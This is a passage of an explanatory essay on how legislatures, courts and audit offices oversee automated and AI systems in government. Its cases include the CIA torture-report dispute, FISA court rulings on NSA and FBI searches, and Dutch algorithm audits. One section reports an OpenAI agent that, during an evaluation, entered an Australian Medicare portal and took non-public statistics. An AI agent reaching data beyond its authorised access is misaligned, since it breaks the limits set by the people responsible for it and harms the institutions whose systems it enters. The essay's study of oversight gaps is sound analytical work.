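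A month later the new chairman, Republican Richard Burr, asked for all the copies back, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SSCI Wants Copies of Full Torture Report Returned*. President Obama's administration kept them but made little use of them. A year after the report's release, the Justice Department had not taken its copy out of the package, according to The Intercept (2016). MPR News' *Democrats upset as agencies return copies of torture report* (2017) reports that the CIA, its inspector general and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence returned their copies in 2017, under President Trump.

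Obama had put one copy in his presidential papers, which are exempt from freedom of information requests until 2029. A journalist sued the committee for the report and lost. In 2024 an appeals court held that the Speech or Debate Clause protects Congress from having to release it, according to The Intercept (2024). The same clause protects senators from being sued for publishing secrets.

### Reading a log on the ministry's computers

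The CIA could watch the Senate staff as they read its records in that building. A finance ministry could do the same if a committee had to examine a tax AI's action log on the ministry's computers. The ministry would see the committee's first searches, for bakers and then for donors to the opposition, and know what the committee suspected. It would have time to prepare an explanation or change the rule that selected the bakers. It could also adjust the search tool to skip certain entries, and the committee might never notice.

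The Senate staff discovered the 2010 removals because documents they had been using disappeared. If the CIA had removed documents before anybody opened them, the staff probably could not have known, since the 6.2 million pages had no index. A numbered list of the documents the CIA supplied would have shown the gaps, provided the committee had held it from the start.

The need for secrecy explains why the CIA kept the files in its own building better than it explains why CIA staff held the administrator rights. The files identified officers, informants and foreign partners, and it would have been disastrous if a foreign intelligence service had stolen them from the Senate. That was a serious argument for keeping them at the CIA, though the committee already kept classified material in the Senate's own secure rooms. The files could also have stayed in Virginia on machines that the committee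 administered.

A committee that reads a governing AI's log should therefore get a complete copy on its own system, or at least agree in writing on who may enter its workspace and what happens after a suspected breach. The accountability board recommended signed agreements of this kind. It would also help if custodians outside the ministry held copies, so that the committee could check that its own was complete.

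### When the president's party runs the committee

A committee with a complete and accurate copy of the log may still not want to read it. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that a modern politician's ambitions depend mostly on a party. James Madison, one of the main framers of the US Constitution, had expected ambition to lead members of Congress to defend their institution against the president. But members of the president's party tend to lose votes when he does badly, so they gain little by exposing him. On this view, Congress and the president check each other when different parties control them, but mostly cooperate when one party controls both.

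Counts of investigations broadly support them, with some disagreement. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) examined heavily publicized investigations after the Second World War and found no marked difference between unified and divided government. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz (2008), in *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations*, measured the number and length of committee hearings and found considerably more investigative activity under divided government. In *Investigating the President* (2016), Kriner and Eric Schickler used hearings going back to 1898 and found that divided government had a strong effect in the House of Representatives but not in the Senate. They also found that investigations lower the president's approval rating. This gives the other party a reason to investigate even when the president has done little wrong, so more hearings do not necessarily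 mean better monitoring.

The CIA inquiry fits the theory only in part. It began under unified government, when Democrats controlled the Senate and the White House, but it concerned a programme of the previous, Republican president. Republican members soon withdrew from it. The committee approved the study in December 2012 by nine votes to six, and a Republican chairman later asked for the copies back. But in the quarrel over the search, Feinstein, the Democratic chair, behaved much as Madison had hoped and opposed a director appointed by a Democratic president, though she went that far only after the intrusion into her own staff's files.

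An AI that targeted the opposition's donors would not provoke the president's party in the same way. If that party held both chambers, its committee chairmen would decide whether to ask for the log.

### Rights for the opposition

Levinson and Pildes suggest giving the minority party some of the power to investigate. One way is to let it chair a committee. In Britain an opposition member must chair the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. A chair can set the agenda, but the majority can still outvote her on the report.

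Article 44 of Germany's constitution obliges the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one, the same share as in Albania. Those members can also insist that the committee take evidence. In 2014 the opposition held only about a fifth of the seats, so the governing coalition lowered the threshold to 120 members until the next election.

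The Bundestag's inquiry into surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which began that year, shows the limits of such rights. Members wanted to see lists of the phone numbers, email addresses and other search terms that the NSA had asked Germany's foreign intelligence service to look for. The lists resembled the instruction field of an action log. The government refused and instead appointed a former judge, Kurt Graulich, to read them and report to the committee. Opposition members sued. The government argued that disclosure without American consent would damage cooperation between the intelligence services, and the Federal Constitutional Court sided with it in October 2016.

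A quarter is also hard to reach when opposition parties won't work together. After the February 2025 election, forcing an inquiry took 158 members. The far-right AfD had 152 seats, and the Greens and the Left had 149 between them. By custom the largest opposition party chairs the budget committee, but in May 2025 the other parties voted down the AfD's candidates for that and every other chair it claimed. They were concerned that the AfD is a danger to democracy.

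The same concern would apply to a log that records the state's dealings with every citizen. The opposition needs enough access to catch a government that abuses an AI, but it may later commit abuses of its own. The graded access that Chan and colleagues suggest would fit here, with a minority entitled to see the log's statistics but not people's names.

### A notice within 72 hours

A committee also has to know that there is something to ask about. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a government notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that the government knew who had deployed and commanded the system and that somebody had assessed whether the attack was proportionate. It would also identify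 the intended targets and foreseeable side effects. The committee could then question the people who made the assessment in closed session. Malik and colleagues argue that officials would find it harder to keep up a lie through repeated questioning than to write a false summary, though they know of no direct test of this.

Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and concluded that at most one, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today. Most of the others can see secret material, but the laws that give them access also keep them away from operations in progress. Australia's committee may not review particular operations, and Britain's needs the prime minister to agree that an operation is over. Even in the United States, the military covers its cyber operations in a briefing every three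 months, though it must report a mission to kill or capture a named person within 48 hours. As a check, they had three instances of a language model code the same laws, and all three reached the same count. They rightly don't treat this agreement as a substitute for a second human expert.

If the proposed duty began only once the government had completed an internal finding, the government could avoid it by not making one. Malik and colleagues would prevent this by having the duty begin at authorisation. They also borrow a rule from Canada, where a minister who blocks the review of a current operation must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does.

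The proposal doesn't cover the AI systems that handle taxes and benefits, but a legislature could extend it to them fairly easily, since tax inspections are seldom secret. A ministry would notify the committee whenever it put a governing AI into service or changed the rule the AI used to select people. The notice should go to opposition members as well as the chair. It would still contain only the ministry's description of the system, so the committee would need the log to find out what the system had done.

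### The Medicare hearing in Sydney

On 6 October 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI about an agent that had got into a government website. The agent worked for OpenAI, not the Australian state, so it was not a governing AI. But the committee had the same difficulty as the Senate staff, because the party it was examining held the records.

During an evaluation on 18 June, the agent had obtained non-public statistics from a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public address. OpenAI said the agent had seen no personal health records.

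The committee has 12 members from the governing Labor Party, the opposition Liberals and the independents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon apologised and said the delay occurred because OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first and its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He promised to notify victims at once in future and supported a legal duty to disclose such incidents.

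Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The portal's logs should have recorded the visit, but his answer suggests that nobody on the government's side had noticed it.

The committee could not find out for itself whether there had been other breaches. Kwon said that OpenAI had found no others in Australia. OpenAI was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of its data for incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Anthropic's head of safeguards testified that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases. Members could question how each company had searched, but they had no copy of the data and no staff able to search it. A mandatory reporting law would make companies disclose the incidents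 they find, but it would not help uncover any they miss.

The committee is better placed to examine the government's part, because it can question ministers and officials. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages reveal delays and worries in Canberra too. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach and OpenAI's late notice "utterly unacceptable". As a Labor member, she may find it harder to be as blunt about delays by Labor ministers.

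## Courts: the US surveillance court and its reliance on agency reports

The committee in Sydney could question OpenAI but could not check its answers. A judge can order a government to hand over its records, declare its conduct unlawful and punish officials who disobey, and in most democracies no minister can dismiss her for it. Most judges deal with an automated system only once, in a lawsuit, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in Washington has supervised several for two decades. These systems collect and search more communications than anyone could check by hand, and almost everything about them is secret. A court supervising a governing AI in a police force or a spy agency would be in much the same position.

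### What the judges approve

Congress created the court in 1978 to rule on requests to spy on people for foreign intelligence. The Chief Justice picks its 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts, where they are appointed for life, and each serves on the surveillance court for up to seven years. At hearings, the government's lawyers present their request, and normally nobody argues for the people under surveillance, who aren't supposed to know about it.

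At first the judges approved targets one by one. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. According to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), the agencies target hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year under this law. They also collect the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search the collected messages for an American by name.

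Under Section 702, the court reviews the agencies' rules once a year. Targeting procedures set out whom the agencies may target, and minimisation procedures set out how they must handle what they learn about Americans. Since 2018, the court has also reviewed querying procedures, which set out when staff may search the data. Agency staff choose the targets and run the searches themselves.

The judges approve a description of the system, and they learn how it works in practice mostly from the people who run it. Justice Department lawyers review the agencies' work and report violations to the court. The court's rules require these lawyers to correct any false statement they have made. The court has a small legal staff and no auditors.

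### The alert list

In May 2006, under another part of the Act, the court let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom and when, but not what they said. Nearly all of them concerned people who were not suspected of anything, so the court allowed the NSA to search the records only for numbers that it had reasonable, specific grounds to link to terrorism.

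In January 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been breaking this condition every day since the programme began. Its software compared incoming records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had passed the test. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), by Judge Reggie Walton, describes how the fault stayed hidden for more than two and a half years. In August 2006 the NSA had reported that every foreign number on the list met the standard, and it repeated this in similar words in every later report. The lawyer who drafted the August 2006 report had asked colleagues to check that it was accurate, and none of them corrected it. The NSA also admitted that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design.

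Some NSA staff apparently believed that the condition applied only to "archived" records. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", because it would have let the NSA escape the condition by choosing where to store the data.

He did not trust the technical repairs either. In April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the records for 2,373 unapproved numbers without realising which database they were using. The NSA retrained its analysts and changed the software to make them confirm that they wanted access. Two analysts then searched for another 280 unapproved numbers that winter.

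In the *Memorandum of US* (2009), government lawyers asked the court not to hold anyone in contempt or refer the matter to investigators. Walton did neither. He let the NSA keep collecting records because it had sworn that the programme was vital, but he barred it from searching them for intelligence unless the court approved each request or someone's life was in immediate danger. He explained that the court had to rely heavily on the government to monitor the programme and no longer had the necessary confidence in it. That September, the NSA regained the power to choose which phone numbers to search.

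An inspector general who wrote the equivalent of such an order might have feared for her job, but Walton became the court's presiding judge four years later. His remedy would also suit AI systems in government. A judge who had lost confidence in a benefits ministry could let its software keep preparing refusals but require court approval before each one took effect.

Tenure did not help the judge find the fault. Anyone who compared the alert list with the list of approved numbers would have seen that 15,900 numbers on the alert list were not approved, but the court had only the NSA's written account of how the lists worked.

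### A sample of 50,440

In a May 2011 letter, the government corrected another of the court's false impressions. The NSA gets some internet messages by tapping data as it crosses the network, which it calls upstream collection. The court had thought that this yielded individual messages to, from or about a target, but the NSA was taking whole "transactions", which might hold many messages. If one email in a batch mentioned a target, the NSA could collect the whole batch.

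According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 2011, the NSA had been doing this since before the court first approved Section 702 surveillance in 2008. Judge John Bates counted it as the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme. (Another concerned bulk records of internet communications. Almost every record in that programme had included some data that the court hadn't authorised.)

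Bates sent written questions, and his concerns led the NSA to examine by hand a random sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions it had collected in six months. Its staff found 5,081 with several messages, and 10 of those contained at least one message sent entirely within the United States. The NSA concluded that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 such transactions a year.

Bates then asked about the rest of the sample. About 90 per cent of the transactions held a single message, and the NSA had not checked whether those messages were domestic. It looked again but gave him no estimate, only an assurance that the rate should be no higher than in the group it had already examined. Bates applied that group's rate, 10 in 5,081 or about 0.2 per cent, and calculated that there could be as many as 46,000 further domestic messages a year.

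This is about as well as a court can do with an agency's data. A judge with no technical staff noticed what the sample had left out and reached a figure several times the NSA's own. But the NSA had drawn the sample and categorized its contents, and the agency could not determine whether 224 of the transactions contained domestic messages. A tax office that reported on its AI in this way could truthfully tell a judge that inspectors had found errors in nearly all of a random sample of the returns the AI had selected. The judge would have to think to ask about the returns the AI had not selected.

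Bates found that the handling of these transactions violated both the Act and the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. On 3 October he gave the government 30 days to fix the problem or stop collecting the transactions. The government chose to fix it with new rules, which Bates approved in November. According to Lawfare, the rules cut the time the NSA could normally keep upstream messages from five years to two, among other changes.

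The court was supposed to decide within 30 days of the government's request in April, but it extended the deadline three times while the NSA gathered facts. The collection continued throughout, because the law allows existing surveillance to go on until the court decides. A ministry whose AI was under review would have little reason to hurry under such a rule.

### Auditing the FBI's searches

FBI staff may search Section 702 data for an American only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Justice Department reviewers have traditionally checked this by visiting FBI offices, sampling logged searches and asking staff to justify them. The reviewers report improper searches to the court.

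A court opinion from April 2022 revealed more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, according to Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. In one case, an analyst searched for over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign in a single batch. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023). Reviewers accepted that reason for only eight of the names or other identifiers in the batch.

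The court had objected to similar searches in 2018. By 2022 the FBI could report new training, new software settings and a rule that a lawyer must approve large batches of searches. Judge Rudolph Contreras described a pattern of "broad, suspicionless queries" but approved the FBI's revised procedures, according to EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023). He warned that he might substantially limit how many staff had access if the violations continued. The public learned of the ruling 13 months later, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023).

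A reviewer applying the authoritarian-conduct criteria would look for searches of a campaign's donors, whatever the analyst's motive, but random sampling is a poor way to find them. If the log records such a search as one entry and she reads one entry in a hundred, she has a 99% chance of missing it. She should take a random sample to estimate how often staff break the rules, and also read every unusually large search and every search that involves a politician, a party or a journalist.

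The FBI's reported record has since improved. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises a report by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. According to the staff report, searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and 98.5 per cent of them followed the rules. Officials say the Justice Department and an FBI audit office now review every such search instead of a sample.

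These figures leave out searches that the software never logged. FBI staff could run a broad search and then use a filter to narrow the results to one person's messages. The FBI did not treat this filtering as a search, so nobody had to approve it, give a reason for it or record it. The Justice Department told the court about this in February 2025, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian report that draws on Wired. The FBI switched the filter off the next month and later restored it with changes.

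On 17 March 2026 the court reportedly found a wider problem with such filters and ordered the agencies to rebuild them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that neither the audits nor the annual count included the filtered searches. The campaign group Demand Progress says the government didn't keep an audit trail for them. If so, nobody may ever know how many there were. The opinion is still secret, so these accounts may be wrong in their details.

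A ministry could make the same omission with a governing AI, accidentally or deliberately. Suppose the tax AI logs each inspection as a decision but treats the order of the inspectors' work list as a display setting. Anyone could then move the opposition's bakers to the top of the list, and a review of every logged decision would not reveal the change. Someone outside the ministry has to decide what the software must record and examine the software itself to check that it does.

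### Advocates for the absent side

Since 2015 the court has had to appoint an outside expert, called an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"), when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that inappropriate. Congress made this change after former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked details of the agency's surveillance. The amici are mostly lawyers with security clearances, though the court can also choose people with technical knowledge. Congress extended the practice in 2024 to the yearly review of Section 702.

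Amici, who give the judges a view other than the government's, have changed some results. In 2018 they helped persuade the court that the FBI's rules for searches broke the law, and after losing an appeal the FBI agreed to write down its reasons before reading an American's messages. More recently, an amicus warned that checks on people trying to enter the country could expose the identities of Americans who knew them, and the court limited what the NSA could pass on. The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that these limits may go too far.

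An amicus gets the legal papers and whatever else the court considers relevant. That is enough to argue that a rule is too loose, but it would not have revealed the 15,900 unapproved numbers, because the papers said the numbers had been approved.

### An expired law and an unpublished ruling

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension. Little changed in practice, because the court had authorised another year of surveillance in March and, according to KIOS, the law lets collection continue until such an authorisation runs out, even if the law has lapsed. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section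 702?*.

The authorisation ends on 17 March 2027. Sledge reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and others are holding out for major reforms, such as a warrant requirement. A bill that passed the House in April would have required the intelligence director's office to review every FBI search for an American each month, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up.

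Legislators sometimes put an expiry date on a risky power to force themselves to reconsider it. In this case, a judge's approval kept the power in use for nine months after that date. A law that let a ministry use a governing AI for a limited time would need to end any court approvals when the law itself expired.

Congress has had to debate renewal without openly discussing the March ruling. Before a Senate vote expected in June, Wyden (2026) could only urge colleagues to read a classified letter in a secure room. The law gave the government until 13 September to publish the opinion or a summary. By late October it had done neither, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, although the attorney general had said he expected to meet the deadline. Meanwhile, the agencies published fact sheets about their compliance,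 which Wired found didn't mention the court's criticism.

The New York Times reported that the Justice Department was appealing the ruling. Wyden complained in the Congressional Record (2026) that earlier administrations had worked with the court to fix such problems. The government is entitled to appeal and might have a good legal argument, but outsiders can't assess it while the ruling is secret. The judges depend on the executive to declassify their own opinion.

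The delay affects how much we can learn from the earlier episodes. The faults in 2009 and 2011 seem to have come more from confusion than from orders, and government lawyers reported them. The court works reasonably well under those conditions. If a president had ordered the search for the campaign's donors, the Justice Department, which answers to him, would have had to notify the court.

### *Clapper* and SyRI

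People outside the government can't appear before the surveillance court to challenge its approvals, so they have tried the ordinary courts. On the day Section 702 became law, a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations sued. They often spoke to foreigners whom the agencies were likely to target, and some had begun flying abroad for conversations they no longer dared to have by telephone.

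The Supreme Court dismissed *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) by five votes to four. To sue in the United States, a person must have standing, which means having suffered a definite harm or facing one that is "certainly impending". The majority thought the plaintiffs were guessing, because they could not show that the government had targeted their contacts or would do so under this law. It also held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they merely feared. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that the harm was about as certain as most common-sense predictions. Because the targets were secret, hardly anybody could have produced the evidence the majority wanted.

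The government had assured the justices that criminal defendants could still challenge the law, because prosecutors would tell them when such evidence was used against them. But prosecutors had not been telling them. One defendant, Agron Hasbajrami, learned of the surveillance only after he had pleaded guilty and begun his sentence. In December 2024 a federal judge in New York held that searching Section 702 data for his messages without a warrant was unconstitutional. Common Dreams' *Boosting Reform Calls, Judge Finds FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches Unconstitutional* describes more than a decade of litigation, during which Congress repeatedly renewed the law. The judge still let the government use the evidence because officials had relied on the law in good faith.

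The baker would have standing to challenge her own inspection, since she knows about it. If an AI moved a builder down a list for permits, he might not suspect it, and after *Clapper* suspicion alone would not give him standing. A law could solve part of this problem by giving people a right to see the AI's entries about them, as long as those entries were not also secret.

A Dutch court took the opposite approach to secrecy. The case concerned System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined government records on work, taxes, benefits, debts, housing and other matters to pick out people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. Authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. They did not tell people that it had flagged them, and they refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that fraudsters would adapt. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued in 2018. Dutch law lets such organisations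 sue in the general interest without identifying a victim.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention requires the state to justify an interference with privacy, and the judges said they could not check its claims about how SyRI worked. For instance, they could not tell whether the state had dealt with the risk of bias against poor people or immigrants. They held that the law offered too little transparency and too few safeguards. The government did not appeal, and SyRI could no longer operate.

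The plaintiffs in Washington lost because secrecy left them without proof, but the court in The Hague ruled against the state for withholding it. The Dutch approach gives a ministry a strong reason to disclose its AI's log, or at least to let an expert examine it. It would be harder to apply to a spy agency, which can have excellent reasons for secrecy, and judges might hesitate to shut down a system they had heard was preventing attacks. Even in The Hague, nobody learned what SyRI had done to the people it flagged, or whether it had treated any of them unfairly, because the court struck down the law without seeing the model.

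### Experts who work for the judge

Judges have secure tenure and can issue binding orders, a combination that is hard to find in any other monitoring body. Their weaknesses in these cases were mostly in getting the facts, and one remedy is to give the judge someone who can collect them. American courts can appoint a special master, an outsider who handles work that a judge has no time or training for, or an expert witness who works for neither side.

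There are precedents for doing this over several years. Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement with the US government set up a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code and staff. In 2013 a federal judge found that the New York police had been stopping and searching people unconstitutionally, and appointed a monitor. The monitor's team has compared officers' reports with body-camera video and found stops that officers never wrote down. A check of the reports alone would have missed those stops, just as the FBI's audits missed the filtered searches.

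The surveillance court could use a similar expert with an account on the NSA's and FBI's systems. She could draw her own sample instead of accepting the NSA's, read the software to see which actions it recorded, and compare the log with records kept elsewhere. She could report to the court at each yearly application. Most courts don't receive yearly applications, but a legislature could create them for AI systems used in government by making permission to use the systems lapse each year unless a judge renews it.

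Such an expert would make the court more of a "police patrol", in McCubbins and Schwartz's terms. One objection is that a judge who spends years directing the repair of a system may find it difficult to condemn it later. Another is that the expert would have to get on with the agency's engineers every day, and might come to see things their way. But the expert would work for a court, so the president could not simply dismiss her as he dismissed the inspectors general.

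He might not need to, since the executive decides who gets a security clearance. If it could refuse to clear the expert the judge chose, or withdraw her clearance halfway through an inquiry, it would have much the same control over her as if it could dismiss her. This problem hardly arises with taxes and benefits, where the expert would have to protect people's privacy but wouldn't need a clearance.

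## State audit offices: the Netherlands and the United States

The surveillance court had to let the NSA count its own mistakes because the court had no staff who could count them. Audit offices do have such staff. Almost every country has a supreme audit institution, which examines how the government spends money and often whether its programmes work. Its auditors can usually demand files and data from a ministry without waiting for a complaint or a lawsuit.

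Most countries keep this office outside the executive, because ministers would otherwise choose and pay the people who check their accounts. INTOSAI, the international association of audit offices, adopted this principle in its Lima Declaration of 1977. The Dutch office, the Netherlands Court of Audit, is an independent High Council of State, according to its *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024). Parliament's lower house proposes the office's members, who serve until retirement age, and only the Supreme Court can remove them. Despite its name, the Court of Audit is not a court and cannot order a ministry to do anything.

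### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Dutch government had no common list of requirements for its algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) wrote one for *Understanding algorithms* (2021). A year later it tested nine algorithms against the list. It chose algorithms that were in use, affected many people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems, and it wanted a mixture of simple and complex software from different parts of government. It published the results below in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) and the full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022).

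| User | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide whether drivers are medically fit | Passed |
| Fine collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Tells municipalities which welfare payments to check | Passed |
| Enterprise Agency | Scores businesses' claims for Covid-19 support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
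| Tax authority's benefits department | Helps decide claims for rent benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension claims | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several counts |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreigner is already registered | Failed on several counts |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts |

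The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and includes ethical questions in each area. The auditors scored the remaining risk on a dozen main elements, such as bias in the data or control over changes to the software. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any of them.

All six organisations that failed were unable to show that only authorised staff could access the data or change the algorithm. Such controls are very important for guarding against political abuse. If somebody changed a tax AI's rule so that it selected more opposition donors, an auditor would need the record of changes to find out who did it.

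The Office for Identity Data had bought its software without agreeing clearly with the supplier what the software should do or how to check it. The office couldn't tell whether the software rejected people of some nationalities more often. The police system learned from past crime figures, and the police had not checked whether this biased its predictions. If officers had patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily, they would have recorded more crime there, and the system could have sent them back.

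These findings don't prove that the six algorithms treated anyone unfairly. The auditors saw the models and could explain roughly how they worked, but to assess bias they relied largely on whether the organisations had done their own checks. Most hadn't, so the Court of Audit could say only that it couldn't rule bias out. It also warned against generalising from nine algorithms it had picked for their risks.

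The auditors had selected a tenth kind of case, the self-learning model that the tax authority used to choose benefit claims for checking, but dropped it because it was no longer in use. The tax authority ran the model from April 2013 to July 2020, and the audit framework appeared six months later. An audit office with the necessary legal powers could have examined the model at any time in those seven years, but it would first have had to know that the model deserved attention.

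When the state secretary for digitisation asked after the 2022 audit, the ministries' own IT and privacy officers said the six algorithms could stay in use while their owners repaired the faults. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called it worrying that the police and the migration directorate disputed some of the findings. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* listed the police system as still in use in June 2024, by which time it had an impact assessment.

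### From a survey to a recalculation

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI and published the results in *Focus on AI in central government*. The organisations reported 433 systems, of which 167 were experiments. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433, and they did not know whether 35 per cent of the systems in use worked as well as they had hoped. Only 5 per cent of the systems were in the public register.

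The organisations also had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, since European law places extra duties on high-risk ones. A survey cannot correct for this, because it relies on the organisations' own descriptions. It is most useful as a list from which auditors can pick systems to examine.

In a related audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined the public cloud services on which such systems increasingly run. *Dark clouds are looming* (2025) reports that ministries had not assessed the risks of 84 of their 126 most important services. One risk is that a foreign government demands data from the provider. That government might then read the log of an AI system's actions if a ministry stored it there.

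In February 2026 a different Dutch body, the justice ministry's inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), showed that redoing an algorithm's calculations can reveal errors that a check of the paperwork could miss. It examined the algorithms the probation service uses to estimate whether somebody will reoffend. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), found that the formulas in one algorithm had been swapped, which made the estimated risk wrong in about a quarter of recommendations. The service uses an algorithm in some 44,000 cases a year, and judges use the resulting reports when they decide on sentences and early release (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

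### The auditors' method and political bias

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have written a shared guide to auditing machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from data. According to the Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, the guide draws on their experience with ordinary software and on pilot audits, and includes a catalogue for auditors to work through. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, an article from the Norwegian office, Beckstrom warns that such software could make discriminatory decisions on a large scale. The guide therefore has auditors examine the project's data, the model and the results for different groups of people, as well as the project's documents.

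This method could detect political bias. The auditor in the baker's case compared how often the tax AI selected opposition donors and other businesses. She could also compare what the inspectors found. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 per cent of inspections of other businesses uncover unpaid tax, but only 12 of the 40 inspections of donors do. The AI would appear to be selecting donors on weaker evidence. If 24 of the 40 donors owed tax, the innocent explanation, that they make more mistakes, would look better. (The comparison can mislead when one group has many more borderline cases than the other.)

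But somebody has to decide to make that comparison. Auditors normally look at groups that discrimination law protects and government databases record, such as women or foreign nationals. To look for political bias, an auditor could start with election results by district, which are public and do not identify individual voters. She would catch an AI that punished whole districts, but she would probably miss one that singled out 1,000 donors spread across the country.

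She also would not learn from the statistics who wanted the donors inspected, and in six of the nine Dutch organisations she might not have been able to find out who had changed the software.

### The American auditors' right to records

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress. It has a budget of more than $900 million and nearly 3,000 staff, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*, an Associated Press report. Its staff include scientists and data specialists. In 2021, the GAO published a framework for auditing AI.

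The GAO's rules give requests from a committee's senior opposition member the same priority as requests from its chairman. If a chairman from the president's party didn't want to see an AI's log, the senior opposition member could still ask the GAO to read it.

By law the GAO may inspect federal agencies' records, with exceptions that include some intelligence work. If an agency refuses, the GAO's head, the comptroller general, can make a written demand, report the refusal to Congress after 20 days and eventually sue. For some records, the president or his budget director can block the lawsuit by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work.

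David Walker, then comptroller general, sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for records of the people who had advised him on energy policy. Judge John Bates dismissed the case because Walker had suffered no injury of his own and no congressional committee had issued a subpoena. Walker didn't appeal. In 2017 Congress passed a law confirming that the comptroller general may sue for records, though a court might still decide that a statute alone cannot create standing.

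Government Executive (2025) reported that OMB, the White House budget office, told the GAO in May 2025 that it would cooperate only when this did not impede the president's agenda. In at least one inquiry, the GAO could not see OMB's data on the release of funds to the Energy Department, but its lawyers got enough information from the department and public sources to conclude that the department had illegally delayed grants for schools. If the inquiry had depended on an AI system's log and OMB had held the only copy, the GAO would have had to sue or give up.

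### *Bowsher v. Synar*

The comptroller general serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. Congress can remove him by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specified reasons such as neglect of duty, but it never has, Walker told Marshall-Genzer (2026) in *Here's why you should care who leads the Government Accountability Office*.

This protection has a drawback, which the Supreme Court established in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). To reduce the deficit, Congress had passed a law that required the comptroller general to calculate how much to cut from each programme and the president to order exactly those cuts. Mike Synar, a member of Congress, challenged the law, and the Court struck down this arrangement by seven votes to two.

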